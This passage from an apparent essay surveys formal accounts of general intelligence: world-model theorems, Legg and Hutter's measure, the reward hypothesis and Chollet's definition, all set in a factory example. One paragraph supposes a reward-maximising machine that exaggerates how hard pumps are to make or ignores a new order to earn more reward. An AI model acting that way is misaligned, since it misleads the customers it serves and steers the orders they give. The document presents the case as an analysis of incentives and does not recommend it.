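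Drexler's model would be a counterexample only if general intelligence had to belong to a single component. The value proposition refers to "a system", which can be a collection. A firm can design and build an aircraft that none of its employees could design and build alone, and the work still requires engineering skill. In the same way, the collection of services could have general intelligence although the seal designer and the invoice checker don't. Drexler's model does show that Work on Command gives no reason to expect one unified mind with lasting goals of its own.

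The boundary of the system also matters. Suppose the software seems to develop new services automatically but forwards every difficult case to engineers in another city. It is then like the two-way radio that Block compares with his lookup table, which gives intelligent replies only because an intelligent person is at the other end. The installation as a whole does the work, but the engineers supply the general intelligence, and their wages are the kind of cost that the retraining clause is supposed to remove.

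Even without hidden engineers, the collection could be too slow. If it needs three days to develop and test a service for the gripper, it can learn the job but can't respond immediately. To be fast enough, it must reuse its services' existing knowledge of grippers, tubes and movement, which again raises the question of what that knowledge must contain.

### What has been proved about world models

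Researchers have long disagreed about whether flexible behaviour requires a world model, which is information inside a system that can be used to predict the effects of its actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine can do without one by looking at the world and reacting. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a world model is necessary for a certain class of agents and goals.

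The environment has a finite set of states and at least two possible actions. For every state and action, there is a fixed probability P of moving to each possible next state. For example, when a robot grips a tube in a particular position, it might lift the tube with probability 0.6 and drop it otherwise. The agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. It receives a goal instead of a reward function, and chooses its actions based on that goal and everything that has happened so far.

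A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can combine into sequences or form alternatives to one another. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

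The agent may fall short of the best possible agent by up to a fraction δ, called its failure rate. If the best agent could achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n.

From such an agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate of each probability P. The error in the estimate is at most

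√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The error shrinks as the agent manages longer sequences of goals and as its failure rate falls. Some values of the formula make this more concrete:

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5,001 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

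An agent with a failure rate δ of 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it can do this for goals of depth n = 501, it must still contain a fairly accurate model. For very competent agents, the formula overestimates the model's error. Richens and colleagues also show that when δ is tiny and n is large, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

The last row of the table matters for safety. An event that happens once in a hundred attempts could have an estimate of zero, because the possible error is twice the probability. As Richens and colleagues note, an imperfect agent, or one with limited goals, may not need to learn about rare events at all. A machine could therefore be good at its job without any information about an unusual way of injuring someone.

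### How an agent's choices reveal its model

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often the robot succeeds when it grips a bent tube. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet either by pressing a red button and then succeeding at most five times in ten attempts, or by pressing a blue button and then succeeding more than five times. The robot has to choose a button first, and it can't affect how often the grip works, so the best it can do is choose the button for the more likely outcome.

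If the grip works 60% of the time, more than five successes in ten tries is more likely than five or fewer, so an optimal robot presses blue. The observer then changes the limit from five to six. "At most six" has a probability of about 62%, so the robot now presses red. From this switch at six, the observer infers that about six successes in ten are typical and estimates the grip's success rate at 0.6. A robot with a higher failure rate may switch too early or too late, and the formula limits how far off it can be.

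More attempts give a finer estimate. Each attempt needs two sub-goals, one for returning to the tube and one for the result. The button adds one more, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. The observer can reconstruct the whole environment, without examining the robot's software, by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

This improves on some older results. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to prove that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that the regulator must respond in a fixed way to each state, and that a device which always did the same thing would qualify. Other theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, describe an agent as if it had beliefs and preferences, but those beliefs needn't be true. The robot, however, can consistently choose good bets only if its choices match the real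 probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents with between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. At the greatest goal depth tested, the average error fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a world model from an agent's behaviour. But because these agents already planned with explicit world models, it isn't independent evidence that agents without them acquire hidden ones.

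### Immediate goals, random choices and hidden states

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes, because the agent needs to know only which action is best. If two glues are equally likely to hold, choosing either is optimal, whether they hold 5% or 95% of the time. An agent needs a world model when it must achieve several things in order, because it then has to compare the chances of whole sequences.

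This helps separate Work on Command from simpler kinds of obedience. A machine that turns on a light whenever someone asks may not need a world model. The theorem is more relevant to an order to assemble a pump without certain defects, because that involves many steps.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed two assumptions from the original theorem. Agents may now choose partly at random and may be unable to see the true state of their environment. An observer can still recover the probabilities if the failure rate is below one half. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin between the red and blue buttons and do at least half as well as the best agent while revealing nothing about the probabilities.

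The result for hidden states is surprising because it holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states. An agent could grip a tube successfully without ever finding out. In the proof, an optimal agent can choose a button, then move at random until it happens to complete the required attempts. Only the choice of button requires information about the world. The agent might not need to know the true probabilities if the goals referred to what it could observe.

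Moving at random works because the agent has unlimited time. Cifuentes warns that a penalty for delay might make the result false. This is a serious problem for applying the result to Work on Command, which includes real deadlines. A robot that moved around the factory at random until it picked up the right tube would take too long for a customer waiting for pumps.

Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals the agent must be good at. For agents that don't choose at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. This makes the result easier to apply, because a real machine is more likely to be good at a limited family of goals than at every goal up to a given depth.

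### From a world model to general intelligence

The theorems support part of the argument for necessity. They show that a system that can handle many long, varied tasks must contain information about what its actions do. Work on Command also requires the system to store this information separately from any task, but the theorems don't. The information may be spread through the system's choices in a form that neither the system nor an engineer could easily revise. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model exists, not that the system uses it to plan.

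If a lookup table like the one in Block's robot gave good responses to every goal in the theorem, an observer could recover accurate probabilities from it by offering the same bets. The table would then contain a world model in the required sense, but Block would still think it had no intelligence. An argument from a world model to general intelligence therefore needs a further premise about how the system acquires, stores or uses the information.

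Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use "world model" for many different things, from programs that generate video to simulators that predict the results of actions. Some count a rule for choosing actions as an implicit model. Evidence that a system has a world model in one sense may therefore be weak evidence that it has one in another.

A larger gap comes from assuming that the environment is stationary, meaning its probabilities never change. An agent could learn them all in advance, stop learning and still satisfy the theorem. Such an agent is close to the fixed matrix of numbers that Steunebrink and colleagues refuse to call intelligent. It is general in that it can accept many goals, but it may be unable to achieve them after someone replaces its gripper.

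Engineers could try to avoid this by treating the type of gripper as part of the state. The probabilities for each gripper would then stay the same, and the agent would only have to notice which gripper it had. But somebody would need to list the possible grippers beforehand, and the theorem requires that the agent can reach every state from every other, so it must always be possible to get the old gripper back. Steunebrink and colleagues want the set of quantities a system tracks to be able to grow or shrink at any time, as the system gains sensors or forms new concepts.

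Richens and colleagues distinguish adapting to new goals from adapting to new environments, and argue that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge. Suppose a pump's handle wobbles whenever its seal leaks. An agent that knows how often both occur after each of its actions can plan well without knowing which causes the other. But if an engineer stops the wobble by fitting a stiffer handle, the agent needs to know whether the leak will stop too. In an earlier paper, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model.

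That earlier result is closer to what the value proposition requires, but it concerns what an agent must know, not how quickly it can find out. Zhu's framework for generalist agents allows the environment and task to differ between episodes but keeps both fixed within an episode. In the factory example, by contrast, the order for pumps arrives while a lamp is half built. Richens and colleagues expect that an agent will have to learn partly on the job where nobody can learn a good model in advance, and that how fast it can interact with its surroundings will limit how fast it learns. A new gripper that takes a second to close can't provide more than 60 trials in the first minute, however intelligent the machine is.

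## Goals fixed in advance and goals given at run time

Under Work on Command, people give a machine its goals while it is running. Reinforcement learning, a large branch of AI, studies machines whose goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. The machine learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A program that learns backgammon by getting a point for each win is a typical example.

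Steunebrink and colleagues claim that Work on Command generalises reinforcement learning, so a machine with a fixed reward function would be a special case. Whether they are right depends on what a reward function can express and who has to write it.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

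Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The rule can take any form, including a person pressing buttons. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1, so any preference for early rewards over late ones is already part of the environment.

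K(μ) is the environment's complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The sum, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that also fits and continues with 58. Simpler environments get more weight, so agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

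A sum over three environments shows how the measure works. The programs here are far shorter than real ones would be.

| Environment | K | Weight | Lamp machine's V | Simple learner's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press whichever button is lit | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sort screws by length | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Assemble a lamp | 6 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.016 | 0.302 |

The lamp machine does the hardest job perfectly but scores about a twentieth as much as a learner that does easy ones fairly well. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

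The full sum includes environments in which the job changes, such as one that rewards lamps for the first thousand steps and pumps after that. But if describing the change takes 20 more bits, this environment has about a millionth of the weight of the one that rewards only lamps. An agent could therefore score highly without being very good at changing jobs in a complicated workshop.

### Why they chose reward instead of instructions

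An agent needs a goal. Legg and Hutter considered building one into each agent, but then the agent would have only that goal. Explaining the goal in words would be more flexible, but the agent would have to understand language, and they wanted to measure dogs and simple programs as well as people. They therefore added a signal that indicates how good the agent's current situation is.

They acknowledge that the agent's goal is then "in a sense" fixed, because it always wants more reward. But the goal is flexible in a broader sense, because the environment can reward anything. A dog may always want treats, but its owner can offer them for sitting, fetching or keeping off the sofa.

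The disadvantage is that the agent has to discover its task. Legg and Hutter note that this makes test results harder to interpret, since a poor score may mean that the agent couldn't do the task or that it never found out what the task was. Alexander's *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* describes a learner that must answer arithmetic questions but knows nothing about its environment. It produces gibberish for millions of turns before it gets an answer right by luck. A machine that can read a specification for a bicycle pump doesn't need this trial and error to find out what to build.

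Many current AI systems accept written instructions, so requiring a factory machine to understand language is more reasonable than it was in 2007. Understanding language would still be a poor requirement for a measure meant to cover every possible agent.

### One reward for every ability

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that wants to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead potential thieves. It doesn't need a separate goal for memory or perception, because getting food already requires both.

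Silver and colleagues think that even an odd reward could lead a machine to develop a wide range of abilities. A machine that got one point for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually set up a pebble-collecting company. They infer that a single reward in a single, sufficiently rich environment could produce general intelligence. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that was rewarded only for the result of a game of Go and still learned openings, tactics and how to balance attack and defence. They admit that such examples are far narrower than the natural world and offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

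They share more with Steunebrink and colleagues than their emphasis on a single reward suggests. They say that a long life can vary in more ways than any agent could be preprogrammed to handle, so the agent must keep learning. They also require agents to act in real time. In their example, a lion keeps attacking while the agent decides whether to run.

Alexander questions the inference from a list of abilities to intelligence as a whole. Silver and colleagues discuss perception, language, imitation and several other abilities, but not the ability to design reinforcement-learning agents. People have that ability, so a general machine should have it too. It isn't obvious, though, that any environment would reward a machine for acquiring it. The omission matters for the 2022 proposal, in which the machine takes over the work of automation engineers. Alexander argues that Silver and colleagues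 should establish that a suitable environment exists before they call reward a direct path to AGI, but doesn't claim that such an environment is impossible.

Goertzel raises a more general doubt in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), where he speculates that a fixation on reward may be typical of early minds that live with material scarcity. He also cites Matt Mahoney's remark that humanity and the internet already exceed one brain in knowledge and computing power, yet don't seem to be reward learners. This is a reason not to assume that every intelligent system has a reward, but it doesn't show that reward would fail to produce an intelligent system.

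Even if Silver and colleagues are right, the pebble collector may be useless in a pump factory. It might learn enough engineering to build excellent pumps, but it would build them only when they helped it get pebbles. *Reward is enough* is mainly about where abilities come from. Work on Command also requires that someone else can decide what the machine uses its abilities for.

### A reward for lamps and an order for pumps

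Suppose a designer gives a factory machine one point for each lamp that passes inspection and takes away a tenth of a point for each wasted part. This works well until a customer asks for pumps. Making a pump earns no points, risks losing points for wasted parts, and takes time the machine could spend on lamps. The better the machine is at maximising its reward, the more reliably it will ignore the order.

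The designer could add a point for each pump, but only after learning that somebody wants pumps. By then the machine is already running, and changing its reward may mean retraining it. The main complaint against an a priori reward function is that someone has to write it before anyone knows what the work will be.

Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, found a similar difficulty even with a goal that never changes. If an agent's only goal is to survive, the obvious reward has one value for being alive and another for being dead, but a single agent can't learn from this because it has never been dead. Designers could add pain as a warning, but the agent would then avoid pain even when it had to endure some to stay alive. Potapov and colleagues conclude that a general machine must either start with strong built-in biases or learn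 better values during its life.

The complaint applies most strongly to rewards for making a specific product. Silver and colleagues allow people to supply the reward while the machine works, through a thumbs-up, a questionnaire or an ordinary sentence. A customer who approves of lamps on Monday and pumps on Tuesday can change what the machine does without anyone rewriting its software.

### Goals as inputs

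Goertzel's "pragmatic general intelligence" lies between a fixed reward and Work on Command. He introduced it in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) to describe people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for certain environments and goals. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives the formula:

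Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ(|T|) V(π, μ, g, T)

The agent receives goals as inputs, alongside its observations and rewards. A goal g is a function that turns a history of events into a reward. V is the reward the agent can expect while it pursues goal g in environment μ during the period T. The factor τ is 1 if the length of T makes sense for the goal and 0 if it doesn't. For example, two seconds is too short to judge an agent whose goal is to build a pump. The weight ν reflects how much each environment matters, and γ reflects how much each goal matters in that environment. Whoever uses the measure chooses both weights.

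Suppose a factory has three products, and each machine gets one trial of a suitable length with each product. The lamp machine scores 1 on lamps and 0 on pumps and mousetraps. A more flexible machine scores 0.8 on lamps, 0.8 on pumps and 0.7 on mousetraps. If lamps have 60% of the weight, pumps 30% and mousetraps 10%, the flexible machine has the higher weighted score, 0.79 to 0.60. If lamps have 95%, pumps 4% and mousetraps 1%, the lamp machine scores higher, 0.95 to about 0.80.

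The second result is reasonable for a factory that almost never makes anything else. But it means a machine's intelligence depends partly on somebody's forecast of the work. A product that nobody thought to include has no weight, so the machine's ability to make it adds nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter avoid this by including every computable environment, but their measure then also counts many environments that no customer will ever encounter.

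Goertzel defines two further measures that suit the value proposition. "Efficient" pragmatic general intelligence divides achievement by the computing resources used. "Intellectual breadth" measures how widely an agent's competence is spread across goals and environments. He treats this breadth as largely separate from how competent the agent is. Neither measure includes the wages of engineers who might have to prepare the machine for each goal.

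The goals in his definition can arrive at run time, but each must come with a rule for scoring histories. A customer who sends a drawing of a pump hasn't supplied such a rule, so a person or the machine must still work out from the drawing which objects would count as success.

### Turning an order back into a reward

A defender of reinforcement learning can answer that re-tasking never required a new reward function. The designer only has to include the current order in the state, meaning the information that the reward depends on. The reward function can then be:

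R(s, c, a) = 1 if action a in situation s completes order c, and 0 otherwise.

Here c is the current order. While c is "lamp", finishing a lamp earns a point. When c changes to "pump", finishing a pump earns the point instead. The machine's job changes, but the function R stays the same. Silver and colleagues' definition of an environment allows this, because it covers environments that change over time and contain people.

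This seems to reverse the claim in the 2022 paper, because Work on Command becomes one kind of reinforcement-learning problem, in which the environment contains customers. But reinforcement learning is also one kind of Work on Command, because a customer can order a machine to maximise a certain number and never give it another order.

A machine rewarded over its lifetime for obeying orders has an incentive to influence which orders it gets. If each completed order earns one point, and a lamp takes ten minutes and a pump takes 30, the machine earns six points an hour from lamp orders and two from pump orders. It could exaggerate the difficulty of making pumps, or ignore a new order until it finishes the lamp it is making. Silver and colleagues describe a harmless example of the same kind of incentive, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness partly by encouraging young children to make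 less mess.

The designer could give three points for a pump so that both jobs earn the same reward per hour, but this requires knowing how long every possible product will take, including products nobody has invented yet. A machine that plans only for the current order, without adding up reward across orders, doesn't have this incentive. The two designs may behave identically on an ordinary day, but they differ when the machine can affect what customers order.

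### What a reward can express

The idea that reward can represent any goal is older than *Reward is enough*. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote that paper, stated it in 2004 as the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

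Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis with an imaginary designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has to convey what she wants through a Markov reward, which depends only on what is happening now and not on what happened earlier. She might accept any behaviour from a set, rank behaviours, or rank the sequences of events they produce. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can capture.

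One case has two states, two actions and a single unacceptable combination. Suppose a robot paints the base of a lamp at one bench and the shade at another, choosing black or white each time. The customer is equally happy with any lamp that isn't entirely white. If the three acceptable lamps must earn the same total reward, the shade's colour can't affect the reward, because two of those lamps differ only in their shades. The base's colour can't affect it either, because two of them differ only in their bases. The all-white lamp therefore earns the same total as the others.

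Alice can get around this by giving a little extra reward for each part painted black. All-white lamps then score lowest, but the robot will paint every lamp completely black, even though the customer likes mixed lamps just as much. She could instead let the robot see the base while it paints the shade, and withhold the reward for a white shade on a white base. The impossibility depends on what the state contains, as did the difficulty with pumps before the designer added the order to the state.

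Researchers have also examined richer ways of stating tasks. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several numbers instead of one can characterise any set of acceptable behaviours, provided the behaviours involve no random choices. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares Markov rewards with alternatives such as linear temporal logic, a language for statements like "eventually finish the pump and never enter the walkway". Markov rewards and linear temporal logic can each express some rankings of behaviour that the other can't, so replacing rewards with logical commands would lose some tasks as well as gain some.

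### The conditions for a single number

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
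- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

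The last condition is needed only because a Markov reward can't depend on earlier steps. If the other four hold, a designer can always define the reward for a step as the amount that step adds to the value of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating this reward may require a complete record of the past, which a machine with limited memory can't keep.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that people's goals always meet these conditions. Completeness fails if some values, such as happiness and justice, can't be compared. Independence excludes some common attitudes to risk. They don't recommend abandoning reward, but want researchers to know what they give up by using it and to consider other ways of describing goals. They also criticise treating learning as a search that can stop once it finds a solution. They would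 rather study agents that keep adapting, which is close to what Steunebrink and colleagues want from a machine that learns on the job.

Removing the reward function does not by itself prepare a system for unfamiliar instructions. The goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem, for example, are combinations of states from a list fixed in advance.

### Safety limits and deadlines

Continuity matters when a constraint must never be traded against output. Suppose a safely built pump is worth 1 point, building nothing is worth 0, and injuring someone is worth minus a million. A machine that maximises expected reward will build the pump whenever the chance of injury is below about one in a million. Raising the penalty to a billion lowers the threshold to about one in a billion, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. A rule that no number of pumps can justify any additional risk of injury therefore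 violates continuity, and no reward can express it.

Few factories would want that rule, because every movement of a heavy arm carries some risk and the safest machine would probably be one that never moved. A more realistic order is to make as many pumps as possible while keeping the chance of an injury during the shift no higher than one in a million. This order violates independence instead. Suppose a fast method carries a risk of one in a million and a slow one carries none. The machine should choose the fast method. But if there is an even chance that the manager will send the machine to another job, where the risk is two in a million, the total risk is 1.5 in a million with the fast method, which breaks the limit, and one in a million with the slow method, which does not. The machine should now choose the slow method, although nothing about the two methods has changed.

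An engineer can often find a penalty that produces an acceptable injury rate in one factory, but the same penalty may produce a different rate in another. A separate constraint on the injury rate avoids this problem. *Three Dogmas* includes constraints among the kinds of objective researchers should consider.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, likewise objects to relying on a single number. Silver and colleagues had argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They regard methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases, and prefer a general method that would cover those cases too. The safety limit is a difficulty for their argument because it isn't a weighted combination. But their main thesis, which they distinguish from the reward hypothesis, doesn't need one number to express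 every goal. It concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing a reward, whatever that reward is. A machine could become generally intelligent by collecting pebbles even if no reward could express everything a factory manager wants.

Deadlines are easier to handle. Suppose a pump is worthless after five o'clock. A minute's delay makes the pump worthless if it would have been ready at the last minute, but does no harm if it would have been ready by noon or if nobody would have made one. The effect of the delay depends on what follows it, which violates temporal indifference. But if the machine can see a clock, the clock becomes part of the state, and the designer can use a Markov reward that gives a point for a pump only while the clock shows a time before five.

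### Orders in words the designer never heard

Adding the order to the state is hardest when the order is unfamiliar. The function R must determine, for every order c that a customer might send, whether an action completes it. A designer can write these rules for lamps and pumps, but an order may refer to something that only the machine has discovered, such as a wobble in the pump handle that comes before a leak. If the designer doesn't know about the wobble, R contains no rule for an order to keep it small.

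Abel and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in 2021. They warn that if Alice thinks of her task in ordinary language, reward may fail to convey it because the two are at such different levels of abstraction. As an example from familiar tasks, they repeat a remark by the computer scientist Michael Littman and others that it is hard to set a meaningful penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

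Silver and colleagues would probably let the customer judge the result, since they say that human feedback can handle vague goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. The machine makes a pump, and the customer feels the handle and gives a thumbs-up, which serves as the reward, so the designer never needs to know about wobbles.

This is a good answer for goals that a customer can judge easily and often. It is less good for an order that the machine must get right the first time, because the reward arrives after the pump is finished and the materials are gone. The machine must work out from the words of the order what the customer would approve of. To do that, it must be able to connect a new description with its knowledge of the world, as Work on Command requires. Reward may have helped the machine acquire this ability, but it doesn't replace it.

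With the thumbs-up, the rule "get as much approval as possible" is fixed before the machine starts work, but the customer decides later whether a wobbly pump is better than a stiff one.

### Who supplies the goal, and when

The claim that Work on Command generalises reinforcement learning is mathematically weak. It is correct for orders such as the safety limit, which no single reward can represent. But for most orders, a designer can include the order and a clock in the state and write one reward that covers them all.

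The claim is more persuasive when it concerns who must work out what each order requires. If a designer must write a new scoring rule for each unfamiliar product, the factory still depends on the engineers that the value proposition was supposed to make unnecessary. If the machine can interpret the order without them, the fixed reward amounts to little more than an instruction to follow the latest order. The customer then supplies almost all the criteria for a good pump, and does so after the machine has started work.

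Legg and Hutter's framework could accommodate goals given at run time. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they wrote that the most accurate description would separate the agent, the environment and a goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. They combined the environment and the goal system for convenience. They noted that a universe has no notion of reward for particular agents, so the reward has to come from somewhere else. In chess, the goal system is the rules, which the players know before the first move, while in a factory that takes orders it includes the customers, who may not know a day ahead what they will want.

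The timing of a goal affects how people can correct mistakes in it. If a designer writes a fixed reward badly, the machine will pursue the wrong thing until somebody changes its software. A customer who gives a bad order can replace it as soon as the first faulty pump appears, as long as the machine gains nothing by continuing with the old order.

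## What "unanticipated" means, and whether any system can be general

Suppose a factory that has only ever made lamps gets an order for bicycle pumps. The factory's owner didn't anticipate the order, but the company that built her machine expected something like it and included a pump-assembly program that she never noticed. The machine starts on the pumps within a minute. Whether this is evidence of general intelligence depends on whether "unanticipated" means unanticipated by the owner or by the company that built the machine.

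### Unanticipated by whom

For the owner, the hidden program is as good as intelligence, at least this time. But it gives her no reason to expect that the machine could also make mousetraps.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes novelty for a system from novelty for its developers. System-centric generalisation is a system's ability to handle situations it has not met. Developer-aware generalisation is its ability to handle situations neither it nor its developers have met. The machine with the hidden program had never received an order for pumps, so it may show the first kind, but it doesn't show the second. The two kinds coincide if the developers count as part of the system.

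The 2022 value proposition requires adaptation to situations unlike those in a system's training data, which, read literally, concerns only the system. The machine with the hidden program might meet this requirement, because a hand-written program isn't training data. But the machine would not save the labour that the value proposition is supposed to save, because engineers did the work on pumps in advance. Developer-aware generalisation is therefore closer to what Steunebrink and colleagues need.

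Chollet's stricter standard also bears on the 2023 disagreement about whether language models were already general. Under that standard, a problem isn't new to a model whose training data included a worked solution, even if no developer knew the solution was there.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly thinks real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without any prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Taken literally, this is too strict, since even a person who solves a strange problem has had years of experience with other things. It is more reasonable if it only rules out training on that kind of problem.

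Testers can keep a task secret from the developers, but they have anticipated it themselves, so their test will contain only situations they thought of. If no tester imagines a visitor leaving a bag in the way of a robot arm, the machine will first encounter that problem in a real factory.

### How different a task can be

A task can be new without being hard to anticipate. A calculator may never have been given a particular pair of ten-digit numbers, but its designers already know that its method will work. Chollet says that such a system doesn't generalise, because it faces no uncertainty. His examples are a program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible game and a sorting program proved correct.

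He describes several degrees of generalisation beyond this. The factory examples in the table are not his.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that a known method already covers with certainty | Sorting a list of orders by date |
| Local, or "robustness" | New instances of a familiar task | A lampshade that arrives slightly off-centre |
| Broad, or "flexibility" | Unforeseen situations across a category of related tasks | Pumps instead of lamps, with bent tubes and a new gripper |
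| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Settling a dispute with a supplier after years of assembly work |

Wozniak's coffee test belongs in the third row, because the machine only has to do household work. Chollet uses "generality" only for extreme generalisation across the range of tasks people encounter. He also considers "universality", which would cover every task that could practically be accomplished in our universe, but he doesn't think it is a reasonable goal for AI.

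Switching from lamps to pumps is therefore evidence of broad generalisation at most. A machine that could switch to any assembly job would be very valuable, but it might not be able to do accounting.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

Chollet argues that skill at a task known in advance is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge into the system or giving it enormous amounts of practice. He imagines a program that stores a good action for each of many situations in a video game and, in a new situation, uses the action stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited practice data for almost any one game, the program could play that game well, but it would still be useless outside it.

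His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it. It had also learned a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Each task contributes roughly this amount to a system's score:

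value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The value is how much somebody cares about the task. Priors are the relevant information the system contains before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is how much of a good solution would still be missing given the system's initial knowledge and the simplest program that did well in training. Chollet measures all three by the lengths of computer programs, as Legg and Hutter did with complexity, and divides each by the length of the shortest adequate solution. The system's intelligence is the average contribution over the tasks in a chosen scope.

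Suppose the shortest adequate program for assembling pumps is 1,000 bits long, and two machines learn to assemble them equally well. The first machine started with 600 of those bits, received another 200 in training and had to work out the remaining 200. If value and skill are both 1, it scores 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.25. The second machine started with 100 bits, received 300 and had to work out 600, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5, even though its finished pumps look the same as the first machine's.

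An example from Chollet shows why a simple rule that fits past experience may not be enough. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One very short rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true. But the next number, −0.1, is also labeled "true". A program that stored both earlier numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. A factory machine may likewise need to record wobbles and odd noises before it has any use for them, even though its memory is limited.

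No one can compute Chollet's formula exactly for a real machine, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) object that his framework gives no quantitative measure of generalisation difficulty. They propose writing solutions as diagrams of standard components and comparing the diagram for a new task with the most similar ones from training. This gives a number but requires a reference solution, so somebody must already have solved the task.

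Chollet's definition is compatible with much of the value proposition, but it measures efficiency by the information a system uses, while a factory owner would measure it by hours and wages. A machine that makes good use of three examples but thinks about them for a month could score highly. For simplicity, he also assumes in his formal model that a system begins each new task with only its built-in knowledge, although he says the model could cover learning across a lifetime, which Work on Command requires.

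### The no-free-lunch theorem

Whatever "unanticipated" means, no system can handle every unanticipated task. Some researchers conclude that no system can be generally intelligent. They often rely on the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method performs better than any other on average across all possible problems.

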